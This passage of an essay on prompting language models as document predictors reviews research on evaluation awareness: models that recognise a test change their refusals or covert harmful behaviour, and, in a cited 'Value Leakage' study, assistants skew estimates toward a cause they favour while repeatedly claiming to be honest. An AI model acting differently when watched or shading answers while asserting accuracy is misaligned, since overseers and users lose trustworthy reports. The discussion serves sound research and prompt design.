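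QwQ-32B also refused less, but this doesn't show that recognising a test causes refusals. Refusals fell even in outputs that would not have mentioned a test anyway, and the loss of the remarks explained only 4% to 10% of the fall. The same neurons contribute directly to refusal. When Feng and colleagues preserved that contribution, about half of the lost refusals came back while mentions of a test stayed rare. In earlier experiments where behaviour changed after awareness was suppressed, the intervention may therefore have altered the behaviour directly.

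The remaining half could reflect recognition that the model doesn't put into words. The score on a probe for such recognition fell after the change, even on prompts where the model had not yet begun to reason. Holding 30,000 neurons linked to tests lowered the score by 1.98, while holding 30,000 randomly chosen neurons lowered it by 1.07. Much of the drop was therefore not specific to the neurons linked to tests.

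Recognising a test may make a model either more or less cautious. According to the 2025 talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, removing a model's awareness of a test increases covert harmful behaviour, and adding awareness reduces it. But Abdelnabi and Salem (2025), in *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models*, point out that a model may also comply more readily with a harmful request if it infers that nothing real is at stake. Recognition therefore probably changes what some assistants do, but the size of the effect depends on the model, the kind of test it infers and how the effect is measured.

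### The missing evidence on base models

None of this shows whether a base model is a corpus predictor or a stream predictor. An assistant learns to refuse in post-training. For a base model, the relevant change is that it predicts the next line of a prompt instead of the next paragraph of a surveyor's report, and no known experiment measures how recognition affects which one it predicts.

The nearest results are about how often base models mention tests. Bharadwaj and Kirk found that the OLMo 3 base model mentioned a test in about 1.2% of its chains of thought at the end of pre-training, but they compared refusals only at later stages. Heidari and colleagues found that adding their test-related direction to the activations of the OLMo 3 base models also made them mention being evaluated more often. In the 32-billion-parameter family, the peak effect was larger in the base model than in any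 post-trained version. Heidari and colleagues didn't measure whether anything else in the output changed.

A direct experiment could start with obscure real documents, cut off partway through. Researchers would find a direction in the model's activations that separates real documents from imitations, then push the activations toward the imitations while the model reads the real text. If the model is a corpus predictor, the probability it gives the true continuation should stay about the same. If it is a stream predictor, that probability should fall and the probability of further instructions should rise. The experiment would need careful controls, as the result from Feng and colleagues shows, because pushing along this direction might also change the model's style or its knowledge of the subject.

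Until someone runs such an experiment, a prompt writer must choose a method without knowing which kind of predictor the model is. The options depend on the writer's access to the model. Someone using an assistant can ask openly for a predicted document, a developer can train a model to recognise such requests, and someone with a finished base model can ask for less.

### Saying openly that a prediction is wanted

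In an open request, the writer might give an assistant the first half of the surveyor's report, say that it is invented, and ask for the text most likely to follow if a surveyor had written it in 2009. The writer can state the date and the kind of author, which a disguised prompt can only suggest. Because the request is not disguised, a small mistake won't expose it.

A base model is likely to treat a request for its best prediction as one more cue and continue it. An assistant will usually follow the request, but its output may still not be its best prediction. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) asked models for their most accurate estimate of quantities such as the number of spots on all living giraffes. The user mentioned a bet that would send money to a good cause if the estimate fell on one side of a threshold and to a bad cause otherwise. The researchers then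 compared estimates with the two causes swapped to see whether the model favoured the good cause.

Most models skewed their estimates towards the good cause to some degree. In one example, the good cause would benefit if the estimate was below 40 million. Claude Opus 4.6 started at 54 million, then revised its estimate to 52.6, 48, 41 and finally 36 million, while repeatedly saying that its answer was honest. Qwen models were often open about aiming for the good cause. In a more realistic test, Claude Opus 4.8 gave a lower probability that the AI bubble would burst when the user was thinking of investing in Anthropic than when the company was OpenAI.

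Many of these biases are small, and the tasks involve giving estimates and advice, not continuing a document. But they show that an assistant explicitly asked for accuracy can still give an answer shaped by its own preferences. Asking for fairness helped only sometimes. When coding agents graded answers labelled with the names of different models, the request removed the bias in Claude Code but not in OpenAI's Codex.

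A prompt writer can make the same kind of comparison. For example, the owner of 4 Mill Row could run two versions of the request, one with a large building firm as the contractor and one with a local charity that trains young builders. If the surveyor blames the cement less often when the charity used it, the assistant is probably not just predicting the report.

### Training with control tags

A control tag marks the kind of text the model should predict. Unlike source metadata, which gives an address or date, a control tag could indicate that a person wrote the document, that a model wrote it, or that someone wants a prediction. Hubinger and colleagues raise the idea of tagging model outputs in the corpus, which might reveal when a model is predicting another model's output. They leave open how well this would work and how later training would affect the tags a model predicts.

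Developers could go further by adding a tag that marks a request for a prediction. They would cut real documents in two, put the tag before the first half and train the model to continue with the real second half. The model would then learn to continue the document even when the tag makes the request explicit. This directly addresses the choice between the two predictors, and ordinary users would no longer need to disguise their requests.

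However, every tagged opening in training would come from a real document, while people would later use the tag with openings they had invented. A model that can tell the two apart could apply what it learned only to the real ones. Adding invented openings to the training data wouldn't solve this unless the developers also had suitable continuations, and continuations written by a model would teach the predictor to predict machine text.

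Tags that identify the author have a different weakness. They depend on developers labelling the corpus correctly. Suppose that models wrote 20% of it, and that the labelling software recognises 95% of the machine-written texts and 99% of the human ones. (These rates are also invented.) Then about 1.2% of the texts tagged as human are machine-written. If the wording of a prompt is 50 times as likely to appear in a machine-written text as in a human one, the model should give a 39% probability to a machine author despite the human tag. Better labelling would help, but only people who control the training can do it.

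### Asking for less

The last option, which works with any base model that is already trained, is to ask for work no better than the model can produce. Hubinger and colleagues point out that asking for better work gains nothing. A prompt for an extraordinary document may well get the best work the model can produce, but a prompt for a merely good document might too, and the extraordinary one is more likely to have been written by an AI.

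They recommend listing several conditions from likely to unlikely, measuring the output under each in turn, and stopping when it no longer improves. The following invented scores show how often a base model would find the correct cause in 1,000 old cases of damp where surveyors later confirmed the cause.

| Rank | Document the prompt appears to open | Correct causes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A reply on a home-repair forum | 41% |
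| 2 | A report by a local surveyor | 58% |
| 3 | A report by a specialist in old buildings | 66% |
| 4 | A conservation society's case study, written after the repair | 71% |
| 5 | The findings of a national inquiry into one damp cottage | 71% |
| 6 | A 2009 report based on a device that can see inside any wall | 69% |

The writer should use the case study. With 1,000 cases per prompt, chance would rarely produce a difference of more than about 4 points. The gain from rank 3 to rank 4 is therefore probably real, while the changes after it could be noise. With 200 cases, chance could easily produce a 5-point gain, and the specialist's report would be the more cautious choice. The order should follow the model's probabilities rather than the writer's.

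There is some evidence that asking for less reduces recognition. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* surveyed open models in scenarios that test for harmful behaviour and found that awareness depended on how plausible the task was rather than on how realistic the scenario looked. Similarly, in Kissane and colleagues' shutdown scenario, making the situation more believable helped more than using real material. Both studies tested assistants, and neither varied the quality of the work the prompt asked for.

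A plausible request also helps because, even with a corpus predictor, the person being predicted may become suspicious. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of running a company by having a model continue an interview with Bill Gates. As the questions turn to one firm's daily decisions, the predicted Gates might conclude that he is in a simulation, and it isn't clear how he would then answer. A more ordinary request, such as one for a surveyor's report on a damp wall, gives the predicted writer no reason to suspect a simulation.

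The main drawback is that the writer gives up any ability the model has beyond what people could plausibly have written, though this hardly matters for a question such as why a wall is damp. Hubinger and colleagues hope that careful conditions can get a model to match what the most capable group of people could produce in perhaps five years under ideal circumstances. Beyond that, they expect a predictor to infer an AI author however carefully someone words the prompt.

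The scores also can't show who the model is imitating. A rise from 58% to 71% could mean that it now imitates a better surveyor instead of an average one, or that it imitates an AI system with extensive knowledge of walls. Before settling on rank 4, the writer should run the byline test on the case study, with real case studies as a control.
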